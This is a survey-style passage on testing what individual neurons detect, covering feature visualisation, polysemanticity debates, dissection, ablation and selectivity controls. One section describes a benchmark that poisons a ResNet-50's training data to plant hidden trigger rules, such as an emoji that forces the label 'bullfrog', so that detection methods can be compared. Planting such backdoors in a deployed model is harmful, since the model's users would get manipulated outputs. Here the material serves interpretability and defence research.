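
### When to use each method

When the weights are available, gradient ascent is the natural first choice. Searching over pixels at fixed norm is suited to finding what activates the neuron most, including patterns that no photograph contains. A generator or diffusion model is more useful when a person must recognise the pattern or the image must work on another model. It is safest to repeat such a search with a different generator and with a method that has no trained prior.

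Evolutionary search is the right choice when responses are available but gradients are not, as with a living neuron or a network behind a company's interface. It avoids the gradient problems that flat activation functions cause, but it needs thousands of evaluations and can only find images the generator can produce. Running 10,000 evaluations is usually practical for an artificial network but uses up much of the recording time in an animal experiment.

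Researchers who have already recorded many responses can instead train a network to predict them and run gradient ascent on that network. Xiao and Kreiman point out that this allows unlimited evaluations, but that the predictions may fail on images unlike those used in training. They suggest combining the two approaches. One way would be to use the predictive network to find candidate images and the neuron's own responses to refine them.

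## Does a neuron have one preferred input or several?

Two searches for the same neuron can end in different images for three reasons. The neuron may have an invariance, so that a continuous family of images activates it equally well. It may respond strongly to several distinct kinds of image, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Or one of the searches may have stopped at a poor local maximum.

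Three small neurons illustrate the difference. Each takes three pixels, $a$, $b$ and $c$, as input, and the image must have norm 1. Suppose for each neuron that one search ends at (1, 0, 0) and another at (0, 1, 0).

| Cause | Neuron | Activation at (1, 0, 0) | Activation at (0, 1, 0) | Lowest activation on the best path between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance | $a^2 + b^2$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
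| Separate preferences | $\max(a, b)$ | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Poor local maximum | $\max(a, 0.9b)$ | 1 | 0.9 | 0.67 |

The activations at the two images reveal the poor local maximum, but they can't distinguish an invariance from separate preferences. For that, one has to follow a path between the images. The simplest path mixes the two images, $x$ and $y$, in gradually changing proportions and rescales each mixture to norm $\rho$:

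$$x(t) = \rho\,\frac{(1-t)\,x + t\,y}{\|(1-t)\,x + t\,y\|}, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

For $a^2 + b^2$, the activation stays at 1 the whole way. For $\max(a, b)$, it falls to 0.71 at the midpoint and then rises again.

A dip on this direct path doesn't prove that the preferences are separate, because equally good images can lie along a curve. For example, a neuron with response $1 - (c - 0.6)^2$ reaches its maximum of 1 for every image with $c = 0.6$. The direct path from (0.8, 0, 0.6) to (−0.8, 0, 0.6) passes through (0, 0, 1), where the response is 0.84. A path through (0, 0.8, 0.6) that keeps $c$ at 0.6 has no dip. To look for such a path, one can place a chain of images along the direct path and run gradient ascent on all of them together, with a penalty on large gaps between neighbours.

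If the activation rises all the way from the worse image to the better one, the worse image was not a peak and the search stopped too early. A true but lower peak is harder to classify, because a neuron that reaches 1 for one pattern and 0.9 for another may respond to both in practice. If nearly all photographs produce less than 0.9, the second pattern is a real part of what the neuron responds to. If many photographs exceed 0.9, the second image is weak evidence about the neuron's strongest responses.

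### One search for each group of real images

Random starts are an inefficient way to find a second preference, because most of them may lead to the same peak, as Erhan and colleagues' nine starts usually did. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, choose the starting points from real images instead. They call each kind of image that activates a neuron a facet. Their procedure for CaffeNet has five steps:

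1. Collect images that activate the neuron. For a class neuron, these are the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class. For a hidden neuron, they are the 1,000 images or patches with the highest activations from a set of 50,000 photographs.
2. Describe each image by its activations in a high layer, and compress this description to 50 numbers and then to a position on a two-dimensional map where similar images lie close together.
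3. Divide the map into $k$ groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each image to the nearest of $k$ centres. For class neurons, $k$ was 10.
4. Average the 15 images nearest to the centre of each group.
5. Run gradient ascent from each average, with random shifts and a total variation penalty.

For the "bell pepper" neuron, the searches produced a single red pepper, several red peppers, yellow peppers and green peppers on the plant. For "movie theater", they produced rows of seats and a lit façade at night. Neurons in the first two layers had no noticeably different facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed in rotation and colour, and in higher layers they differed in the number and kind of objects.

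Nguyen and colleagues also ran a test that resembles following a path, in which they mixed two photographs from different groups in varying proportions and started a search from each mixture. For the "ostrich" neuron, the searches usually ended with either large heads against the sky or distant birds on a plain, rather than a blend. A neuron such as $\max(a, b)$ behaves the same way, because searches that start on either side of the boundary climb to different peaks. However, searches that began from photographs of stuffed or cut-open peppers ended with whole peppers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that whole peppers may be reachable from a larger region of starting images, or that the network never learned to associate stuffing with peppers.

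K-means returns as many groups as the researcher requests, even if the images form a continuous range, so the number of facets in the results doesn't show how many preferences the neuron has. Nguyen and colleagues describe finding the true number as an open problem. The starting image can also leave its colours and layout in the result, so it is informative when very different starts lead to similar results. In one case, searches that started from a white photocopier and from a truck both ended with a yellow dog.

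Some hidden neurons seemed to combine unrelated things. An image for one neuron in the sixth layer looked like a mix of a scuba diver and a turtle, and the 15 photographs that activated this neuron most also included whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues proposed "something underwater" as a description, but they could not tell whether the neuron detects this general idea, mixes several specific ones, or only appears mixed because the groups were impure. Two other visualisation methods did not settle the question.

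### Optimising a varied batch of images

Cadena and colleagues don't need real images to supply the variety. They start with a batch of white-noise images, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and change them all at once to maximise

$$\sum_i f(x_i) \;+\; \alpha \sum_i \log P(x_i) \;+\; \lambda \min_{i \ne j} d(x_i, x_j).$$

The first term rewards strong activation. The second uses $P(x_i)$, the probability that a generative model of natural images assigns to image $x_i$. The third rewards distance between the two most similar images in the batch. Cadena and colleagues measure this distance by comparing activations in the preceding layer. They fix the norm of every image at half the average for natural patches of the same size.

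The smallest distance between images is a better target than the average distance. Suppose four images lie on a circle of equally good phases, as they can for a neuron with square pooling. If two images share one phase and the other two share the opposite phase, the average squared distance is the same as when all four are evenly spaced. The smallest distance is zero when any two images share a phase, so maximising it rules out duplicates.

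The weight $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between variety and activation. Cadena and colleagues doubled it repeatedly from 0.02 to 20.48 and kept the largest value at which the average activation stayed above 90% of the maximum. They first tested the method on Hubel and Wiesel's model of a complex cell, which responds to every phase but slightly more strongly to one, and lowered the threshold to 80% for this model. Without the third term, four of six searches ended at the single best image. With a suitable $\lambda$, the six images covered the full range of phases evenly.

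In the early and middle layers of VGG-19, the batches showed two kinds of invariance. One neuron responded to a dark grid on a lighter background, regardless of the lines' position or orientation. Cadena and colleagues call such neurons texture detectors. Another responded to a circular pattern in the lower half of its receptive field, even when the pattern's size and colour changed. They call such neurons shape detectors.

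One test of how well a neuron tolerates shifts is to optimise an image twice as large as its receptive field so that every crop activates the neuron. This worked for many texture detectors but not for shape detectors, which need particular structures in particular places. A second test is to average two images from the batch and rescale the result to the usual norm, which gives the midpoint of the direct path between them. The activation at the midpoint stayed high for shape detectors but fell substantially for texture detectors, because averaging two grids destroys both.

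The texture detectors are thus a real example of the curved family above. Sliding a crop across the larger image changes the input gradually while the activation stays high, but the activation dips along the direct path between two images that strongly activate the neuron. Anyone who checked only the direct path might conclude that such a neuron has several separate preferences.

These results seem to conflict with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that neurons in the first two layers have no distinct facets. The networks differ, but the methods may also explain the discrepancy. Averaging 15 striped patches with different phases cancels most of the stripes, so Nguyen and colleagues' starting images would not preserve the variation that Cadena and colleagues found. A varied batch from Cadena and colleagues' method can't distinguish an invariance from separate preferences unless one also follows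 the paths between its images, because for $\max(a, b)$ the method would place images at both peaks.

### Polysemantic neurons

A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to several apparently unrelated things. The best-known example is neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues concluded in *Zoom In* (2020) that the network packs unrelated features into the same neurons.

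Their explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that the two terms differ: polysemanticity is something researchers observe, and superposition is one possible cause. For example, two neurons can represent three features if each feature produces one of these pairs of activations:

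$$(1, 0), \quad (-0.5, 0.87), \quad (-0.5, -0.87).$$

A later neuron can detect a feature by using its pair as weights and applying a ReLU. If only the first feature is present, its detector outputs 1 and the other two output 0. If the first two features are both present, their activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and their detectors each output only 0.5. Packing features this way therefore works best when they rarely occur together. It also makes the individual neurons hard to interpret, because each one helps represent several features.

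If networks do this, a preferred input shows only one of the features a neuron responds to, and researchers should study combinations of neurons instead. Sparse autoencoders try to recover the original features from such combinations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1's early layers. The autoencoders revealed curve detectors for orientations that no single neuron had seemed to cover, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features.

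### Cammarata's reversal

Cammarata, now at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has since changed his mind. His October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He thinks architectural problems overloaded the later layers and weak tools made the neurons there look less coherent than they were. He calls the essay informal and "a working hypothesis".

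His main evidence is an improved version of the network. He and Olah had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer. The new version has the same size and training data but newer architectural features, and he reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in its last layer are easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones responded to broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than to mixtures of unrelated things.

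This is good evidence that a network of InceptionV1's size can perform its task without many polysemantic neurons. It is weaker evidence about the original network, whose architecture still produces deep layers that are hard to interpret when Cammarata retrains it. He followed some of its least interpretable neurons during training and found that they gradually came to respond to related inputs, a process he calls recursive generalisation. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

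Cammarata claims that there is a reason for the combination of inputs a neuron responds to, which is compatible with the neuron having several preferred inputs. Recursive generalisation could leave the neuron with separate peaks whose connection can't be seen in the finished network, and a search would then still produce images that look unrelated.

The technology journalist 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that an ordinary search tends to add fur and whiskers, or to get stuck among images of dogs, because ImageNet contains many cats and dogs. Cammarata's team adjusted the regularisation so that the search follows the activations of real images, and also looked at what suppresses each neuron most. They concluded that neuron 4e:55 detects V shapes, including fox faces, flames and the jets of a fireboat, and that round shapes such as balls and wheels suppress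 it.

On this account, the cat faces and car fronts belong to one family. But almost any two objects have some shape in common, so the explanation needs to be tested on V shapes that weren't used to form it. These should activate the neuron about as strongly as cats and cars do. The suppressing images also need careful interpretation, because InceptionV1's ReLUs pass the same zero to later layers for a round shape as for anything else that leaves the neuron inactive. A search guided by real images also tends to produce more readable pictures whatever the neuron does, so the percentage of interpretable neurons depends partly on the method.

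Cammarata also retrained the network with one early layer cut from 480 neurons to 10. According to 高, the ten neurons remained interpretable but responded to a wider range of features. One responded to curves at many angles and to rings. Superposition might have produced neurons that respond to unrelated features, but it should help most with features that rarely occur together, and curves and edges appear in nearly every photograph. A later layer with rarer features would be a harder test.

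### The companion paper and the replies

Cammarata gives rougher figures for language models, treating the positive and negative activations of each neuron as two separate "poles". He estimates that in Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. He stresses that these numbers depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job.

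In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (November 2026), including Cammarata, studied a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they tested to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also grouped each neuron's strong activations by the computation those activations supported. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest, but the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

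Tigges and colleagues then used AI agents to write a description of each neuron. Using the description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This is fairly easy, because even a vague description can rule out most random text. A stricter test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations word by word, which undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The descriptions could also be used to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Such text is the language-model counterpart of a synthesised preferred input.

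*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports mixed reactions to Cammarata's essay. Neel Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind has trained many sparse autoencoders, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

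inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested the sparsity result on 23 open models, because the companion paper's figures came from only one. Allowing the same 2.9% rise in error, the share of neurons that a model needs for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. An explanation of a single prediction may therefore involve more neurons as models grow, even if each neuron is easy to describe. This test doesn't measure how many meanings a neuron has.

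Work at Anthropic distinguishes what activates a neuron from what the neuron does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts to a language model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron makes the word "John" more likely both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in a prompt about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron has the same effect on the output in both cases. Feature visualisation examines only inputs, so it would make this neuron's role look less coherent than it is.

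Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the same networks' residual stream (the running list of numbers that passes from layer to layer), but not in the neurons that Goodfire studied. If this is right, sparse autoencoders could be useful for the residual stream and unnecessary for those neurons.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the outcome. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership and that Sam Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This makes independent replication more important, especially for the InceptionV1 results, because the replies by inneratom-ai and by Shone and Dunlap concern language models.

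### What one image can establish

A single image can show that a description of a neuron is too narrow. For example, a neuron does not detect only cats if an image of a car front activates it just as strongly.

A single image can't show that a description of a neuron is complete. If 5% of random starts lead to a second preferred input, it takes 59 starts to have a 95% chance of finding it. Starting from groups of real images can find it sooner, but only if the collection includes examples of it. A single image also doesn't show which of its details matter. For the grid detector in VGG-19, the exact position of each line would be an arbitrary result of the search.

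Publishing several images for each neuron is more informative than publishing one, especially with each image's activation and the lowest activation on the best path found between them. Readers can then see whether the images are variations on one pattern or the neuron needs more than one description.

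## Which tests show that a neuron is selective for what its image shows?

A high activation is weak evidence that a neuron detects the pattern in its image, because the search only raises the activation, and even a neuron with random weights has a preferred input. Suppose a linear neuron takes a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels. Its responses to random images of a fixed norm average zero, and their standard deviation is 1/28 of its response to the preferred image of the same norm (28 is the square root of the number of input values). Every such neuron, trained or not, therefore has an image that activates it 28 standard deviations above average. For a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels, which has three values per pixel, the figure is 346.

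Selectivity also depends on how the neuron responds to other inputs. Suppose the preferred input looks like a face, and the neuron fires for 90% of photographs with faces but also for 30% of those without. If 1% of all photographs show a face, then faces appear in only about 3% of the photographs that make the neuron fire. The image would accurately show what the neuron prefers, but calling the neuron a "face detector" would be misleading.

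### Other neurons and real photographs

The tests that take the least work need no new images. Erhan and colleagues' matrix, which compares every neuron's response to every neuron's image, shows when an image activates many neurons equally. Looking at the dataset examples that activate a neuron most shows when a description doesn't fit what the neuron responds to in practice. *Curve Detectors* describes a neuron in InceptionV1, 4a:406, that seemed to detect upward-facing curves but also responded at two other angles. Photographs showed that the neuron responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle, which explained the combination.

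A neuron's top examples are the images in a collection that activate it most, so they show only the highest part of its activation range and depend on what the collection contains. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, the real images that most activated a neuron for human bodies were all black and white. This isn't evidence that the neuron prefers black and white, because the test collection contained no colour images.

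### A face neuron trained without labels

Quoc Le, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues trained a nine-layer network to reconstruct frames from 10 million YouTube videos, without labels, and then looked for a neuron that responds to faces. They combined the neuron's preferred input with a large labelled test and several controls.

Their test set of 37,000 images contained 13,026 faces from the Labeled Faces in the Wild dataset, and the rest were random images from ImageNet. For each neuron, they tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation to separate faces from other images, and kept the best accuracy. They repeated this for human bodies and cat faces, with the same proportion of positive images.

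| Method | Faces | Human bodies | Cat faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering no | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best neuron in the untrained network | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best neuron in the first layer | 71.0% | 67.2% | 67.1% |
| Best linear filter | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best neuron in the trained network | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |

Always answering no gives 13,026 errors on the face test. The best neuron makes about 6,770, or 48% fewer, but its accuracy doesn't distinguish false alarms from misses. If the errors were all false alarms, the neuron would respond to every face and to 28% of the other images. If they were all misses, it would miss half of the faces but never respond to anything else. The difference matters where faces are rare, because in a collection with 3% faces, a neuron of the first kind would be wrong nine times out of ten when it fired. Le and colleagues report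 that faces tended to push the activation above zero and other images below it, so the errors were probably a mixture of both kinds.

They then checked what the best neuron responds to in two ways. They looked at the 48 test images with the highest activations, and they ran projected gradient steps with a line search at norm 1. The preferred input looked like a face. (The printed formula asks for the image that *minimises* the neuron's output, but the text describes maximising it, so the formula is presumably a misprint. Taken literally, it would find the image that suppresses the neuron most.)

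The 48 top images add little evidence of selectivity, because Le and colleagues had picked this neuron for how well it separated faces from everything else in the same test set. The synthesised image is better evidence. The faces and the other images in the test set came from different collections, so a neuron could have scored well by detecting a difference in framing or background. The search that produced the synthesised image used neither collection, and there would be no particular reason to expect a face from a neuron that detected only such a difference. The result for human bodies also helps, because those positive and negative images came from a single collection, and the trained neuron still beat the untrained network by 10 percentage points.

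### The effect of choosing the best neuron

Le and colleagues chose both the neuron and its threshold on the same images they used to report its accuracy, which biases the 81.7% figure slightly upward. With 37,000 images, the accuracy of any one neuron varies by chance with a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points. Even the highest-scoring of a million equally good neurons would gain only about one point by chance.

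The untrained network is a useful control because it too was tested with its best neuron and threshold. It reached 67.0%, only 2.2 points above always answering no. The linear filters were selected in a similar way. Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) explain in the *Appendix* that they took 100,000 random patches from the training frames, compared each one with every test image, and kept the best patch and threshold. Used as a template, that single patch reached 74.0%, more than the best first-layer neuron. The fair measure of what the deep network adds is its 7.7-point lead over this template.

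In the most informative control, Le and colleagues ran a face detector over the training frames, removed every frame in which it found a face, and retrained the network. The best neuron's accuracy fell by 9.2 points to 72.5%, so that part of its accuracy depended on the frames with faces. It was still 5.5 points above the untrained network, so some of the ability to separate faces from other images comes from features learned from the remaining frames. A comparison with the untrained network alone can't separate these two contributions, because that network has learned neither general features nor faces.

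These controls compare accuracy rather than preferred inputs. An image from the untrained network would also have been useful, because convolution and pooling can produce clean stripes without training. However, stripes are very different from a face, and the proof about stripes requires filters to be shared between positions, which they aren't in this network.

### Scaled, rotated and shifted faces

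A neuron could also pass the face test by matching one template at one size and position. To check for this, Le and colleagues scaled and shifted 10 face images and measured the neuron's average response. They also used 10 sequences of photographs in which a head turns to the side. The response was robust to scaling, shifting and turning.

The test uses only ten faces, and an average can hide one face for which the response drops sharply. A neuron that responded strongly to every image would also pass, so the test supports the claim about faces only in combination with the accuracy result. Applying the same changes to other objects would show whether the neuron responds weakly to them at every size and angle.

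### Network dissection

Le and colleagues tested three concepts they had chosen in advance. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, test 1,197 at once. They assembled a collection of images, called Broden, in which people or programs have labelled colours, materials, textures, object parts, objects and scenes, mostly pixel by pixel. The method scores a whole channel, using its responses at all positions:

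1. Run every image through the network and record the channel's activations.
2. Find the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image and mark the region $M$ above the threshold.
4. Compare $M$ with the region $L$ that carries a concept's label.

The score is the intersection over union, summed over the images:

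$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum |M \cap L|}{\sum |M \cup L|}.$$

For example, if the channel marks 500 pixels, the label "dog" covers 1,000, and 300 are in both, the score is 300/1,200 = 0.25. Bau and colleagues call a channel a detector for its best-scoring concept if the score exceeds 0.04.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises this threshold as surprisingly low. It also points out that even the best examples on display reach only about 0.30, and that few channels exceed 0.04 even in the network with the most detectors. The criticism of the threshold is fair, because two equally large regions can reach 0.04 by sharing less than 8% of their area. But the top scores are low partly because of the method. If the marked region covers 0.5% of the pixels and the concept covers 2%, the score can't exceed 0.25, even if every marked pixel is correct. Bau and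 colleagues say that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

Human raters also judged whether the automatic labels fit. They saw 15 images for each channel of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the most strongly activating regions highlighted. For the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. For the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%. The method can only choose labels in Broden, which explains some of the failures. It labelled one channel "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

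A further control tests whether any combination of channels would match some concept, given 1,197 to choose from. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer with random mixtures of them. For example, two channels $p$ and $q$ could become $(p+q)/\sqrt2$ and $(p-q)/\sqrt2$. The mixtures contain the same information, but they matched 80% fewer distinct concepts. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) retrained the later layers on the original channels and on mixtures, and reached almost the same accuracy with both (51.9% and 51.7%). The individual channels therefore match more concepts than the task requires. This is good evidence that the labels are more than coincidence, although a single label can still be wrong.

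### Every activation level

Cammarata and colleagues studied ten curve detectors in layer 3b of InceptionV1 and tested one, 3b:379, especially closely. They were concerned that a neuron might respond to curves when it fires strongly and to something else when it fires weakly. Neither the preferred input nor the photographs that activate the neuron most would show these weaker responses.

Cammarata therefore sorted more than 800 photographs by hand, without seeing their activations. The photographs were sampled equally from each range of activation. The four groups were curves like the one in the preferred input, imperfect curves, curves facing another way, and images without a curve. The groups separated clearly by activation. If an unrelated kind of image had made up 0.5% of the sample, the chance of drawing none would have been about 2%. At 0.1%, it would have been 45%, so the test does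 not rule out a rare second function.

Neuron 3b:379 fires in only 11% of cases, and mostly weakly. To judge how much the rare strong activations matter, *Curve Detectors* multiplies each activation by how often it occurs. For example, if a neuron gives 10 for 10% of images and 500 for 0.2%, each group contributes 1 to the average output. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the output of 3b:379.

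That leaves 45% for images that Cammarata had not classified as curves of the right kind. He and his colleagues think much of this is labelling error. They calculated which neurons in the previous layer had contributed to each pre-activation and synthesised an image to display the contributions. The image often showed a faint curve that Cammarata had overlooked. This evidence is partly circular because the contributing neurons mostly detect lines and small curves, so an image built from them will tend to contain lines and curves whatever was in the photograph. A better check would be to ask people who haven't seen the synthesised image whether the photograph has a curve there.

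### Drawn curves, angles and a hand-built copy

Drawings of curves can rule out the possibility that 3b:379 detects clocks, which appear in many of the photographs that most activate it, because the drawings contain nothing but a curve. Cammarata and colleagues drew curves with different orientations and radii, and some activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above the neurons' average activation for photographs. This is strong evidence of selectivity because the researchers chose the drawings from their description of the neuron. The same figure would not be strong evidence if the image had been synthesised by following the neuron's gradient.

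A curve detector responds weakly to straight edges, so it might respond to any shape that contains edges at the right orientation. To test this, the researchers also drew angles. The response was strongest where the angle most resembled the preferred curve, and rounding the corner step by step raised it further. In another test, they rotated photographs and recorded all ten neurons. Each neuron responded most around its own preferred orientation, and as one neuron's response faded, another's rose.

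Barely visible changes in a drawing's orientation or radius sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations. A single drawing is therefore unreliable evidence, whether the neuron responds to it or not, and a grid of many drawings is much more reliable.

A different kind of test uses the network's weights. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, worked out from the weights how earlier neurons combine to detect curves, then built their own curve neurons by hand using the same principles. The hand-built neurons responded to drawn curves approximately as the learned ones did, across a range of radii and orientations. This test exposes a plausible explanation that leaves out a necessary step, because a copy built from it would fail. But agreement on drawn curves doesn't guarantee agreement on photographs. A stricter test is to replace the learned neurons with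 the copies and measure how well the network still classifies images.

### Removing the neuron

A neuron can detect something that the rest of the network ignores. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* raises this as an objection to both activation maximisation and network dissection, since no test based on the neuron's own responses can reveal it. To find out whether the network uses the neuron, one has to remove it, usually by setting its output to zero, and see what changes.

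*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) measures how well a scene classifier recognises ski resorts after the removal of a few channels labelled as detecting snow, mountains, trees and houses. If the labels are right and the network uses these channels, accuracy should fall more for ski resorts than for kitchens.

How important a channel appears when it is removed depends on how accuracy is measured. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) compares the drop in overall accuracy with the largest drop for any single class. Suppose a network has 1,000 equally common classes, and removing one channel lowers the accuracy for "ski resort" from 80% to 50% and changes nothing else. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.03 percentage points, so someone who looked only at that number would conclude that the channel is useless.

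If two channels both detect snow, removing either one may have no effect, so the researcher has to remove them together to see their role. Removing a channel by setting its output to zero can also harm performance for reasons unrelated to the concept, because later layers may never have received a zero from that channel during training. Setting the channel to its average output instead disrupts the network less. Removing randomly chosen channels shows how much harm to expect from any removal.

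### Planting the answer

All of these tests are hard to score because nobody knows the right description of an ordinary neuron. Xiao and Kreiman solved this problem for simple patterns by constructing artificial neurons. Casper, Li and colleagues solved it for a full image classifier in *Benchmarking Interpretability Tools for Deep Neural Networks* (2023) by planting features in the classifier. They then tested whether visualisation methods let people find those features.

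They retrained a ResNet-50 for two passes through its data after altering a small fraction of the images or labels. The network learned twelve hidden rules, known as trojans, in which a particular trigger makes it give a wrong answer. For example, a small smiley-face emoji makes it classify almost any photograph as a bullfrog. The triggers were of three kinds:

- Four were small patches pasted into the photograph, such as the emoji or a strawberry.
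- Four were styles, which redraw the whole photograph in the texture of, say, jellybeans or wood grain.
- Four were objects already present in the photograph: a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut.

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that the rules had success rates of 82 to 100% for the patches and styles but only 31 to 43% for the objects.

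Casper and colleagues tested nine methods. They used each method to produce 100 images per trigger and kept the ten that best achieved that method's objective. For each method, they showed these images to 100 people, who had to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods together.

| Method | How it makes its images | Result |
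|---|---|---|
| TABOR | Optimises a trigger with penalties on its size and norm | Among the worst |
| Feature visualisation in Fourier coordinates, for the class neuron or for hidden neurons | Maximises activation over wave coefficients | Among the worst |
| Feature visualisation with a CPPN, for hidden neurons | Maximises activation, with a small network drawing the image | Worse than for the class neuron |
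| Feature visualisation with a CPPN, for the class neuron | As above | Among the best |
| Adversarial patches | Optimises a patch that works in many photographs | Fairly successful |
| Robust feature-level adversaries, in two versions | Optimises a patch drawn by an image generator | Among the best |
| SNAFUE | Finds real image patches that affect the network like a synthetic one | Among the best |

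*Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* reports that people found the triggers at most 49% of the time overall, when they saw the images of all nine methods combined. Nothing worked reliably for the style triggers.

This poor result for ordinary feature visualisation doesn't show that its images misrepresent what activates the neurons most. The "bullfrog" neuron still responds to bullfrogs, so a search for the image that activates it most can correctly return a frog and miss the emoji, even though the neuron responds to both. The benchmark tests whether a method finds something unexpected, which is harder and often more useful than finding the strongest activation.

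The result for hidden neurons is also harder to interpret because the software sometimes failed to produce an image and returned a blank grey one. Casper and colleagues had also chosen the ten neurons in the second-to-last layer that most increased the class score on ordinary photographs. Those photographs contain no pasted patches, so the chosen neurons may not have been the ones that detect the trigger.

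### The 2024 competition

Casper and colleagues then invited others to beat 49% on the same twelve triggers. They also revealed that the network had four more, all everyday objects, and asked for guesses. Four teams entered new methods:

- Jieun Yun and colleagues trained an image generator to produce patches that cause the wrong answer without resembling the target class.
- Hayden Moore and colleagues optimised a trigger, described it in words with CLIP, and used a diffusion model to make it clearer.
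- Angus Nicolson's method, which *TextCAVs* (2024) describes in detail, produces words instead of images. It translates a word's CLIP representation into the network's activations and measures how much a small change in that direction raises the class score.
- Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow used feature visualisation on pixels, with light regularisation and a reward for variety.

Yun's team set a record on the twelve known triggers, and MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* ranks Moore's team second, Nicolson third, and Tagade and Rumbelow fourth. A fifth entrant, Jord Nguyen, used SNAFUE to guess the secret triggers. The table gives each entry's guesses and the wrong class that each trigger produces.

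| Entry | Lawn mower (answer: spoon) | Drum (carrot) | Coho salmon (chair) | Punching bag (potted plant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun's team | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| Nicolson | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| Moore's team | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Tagade and Rumbelow | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| Jord Nguyen | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

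Some of the wrong guesses may accurately describe what the network learned from ordinary photographs, since boxing gloves are used with punching bags and a barrel looks like a drum. Tagade and Rumbelow noticed the same problem in their own images. The strong natural features of a class tended to crowd out the planted one, even though they had already replaced the usual class score with another objective to reduce this.

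Both entries that found all four triggers compared the altered network with an unaltered one. Nicolson looked for words that affected the altered network but not the unaltered one, and Yun's team used differences between the two networks' predictions. Comparing the networks removes the class's normal features. This is impossible when a network learns a strange feature during ordinary training, because there is no clean copy to compare it with.

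Four of the five entries found at least three triggers. All four found the chair, although that trigger worked on only 17.6% of images. Casper and colleagues conclude that current methods can reveal planted patches and objects but still struggle to reveal styles. They suggest that styles may be hard to visualise, or that people may fail to recognise them in the images.

Even a high score on the benchmark would leave some doubt about whether a method works on hidden neurons, because the planted rules all concern class outputs and the researchers chose triggers that anyone can recognise and name. Survey participants also only had to pick from eight options, which is easier than describing an unfamiliar image unaided. Casper and colleagues warn against treating failure on the benchmark as strong evidence that a method is worthless.

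### A test protocol

For a single neuron in a network whose weights are available, a reasonable sequence is as follows.

1. **Use several seeds.** Run the search from at least ten random starts, keep every image and its activation, and write down a description of the neuron before looking at any test photographs.
2. **Use a second method.** Repeat the search with a method that has a different bias, such as MACO or a generator after projected gradient ascent. Drop from the description anything that appears with only one of them, unless a later test supports it.
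3. **Test on held-out images.** Collect photographs with and without the pattern from the same source. Choose the threshold on one half, and the neuron too if there is a choice. Report misses and false alarms separately on the other half. With 1,000 images in that half, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points.
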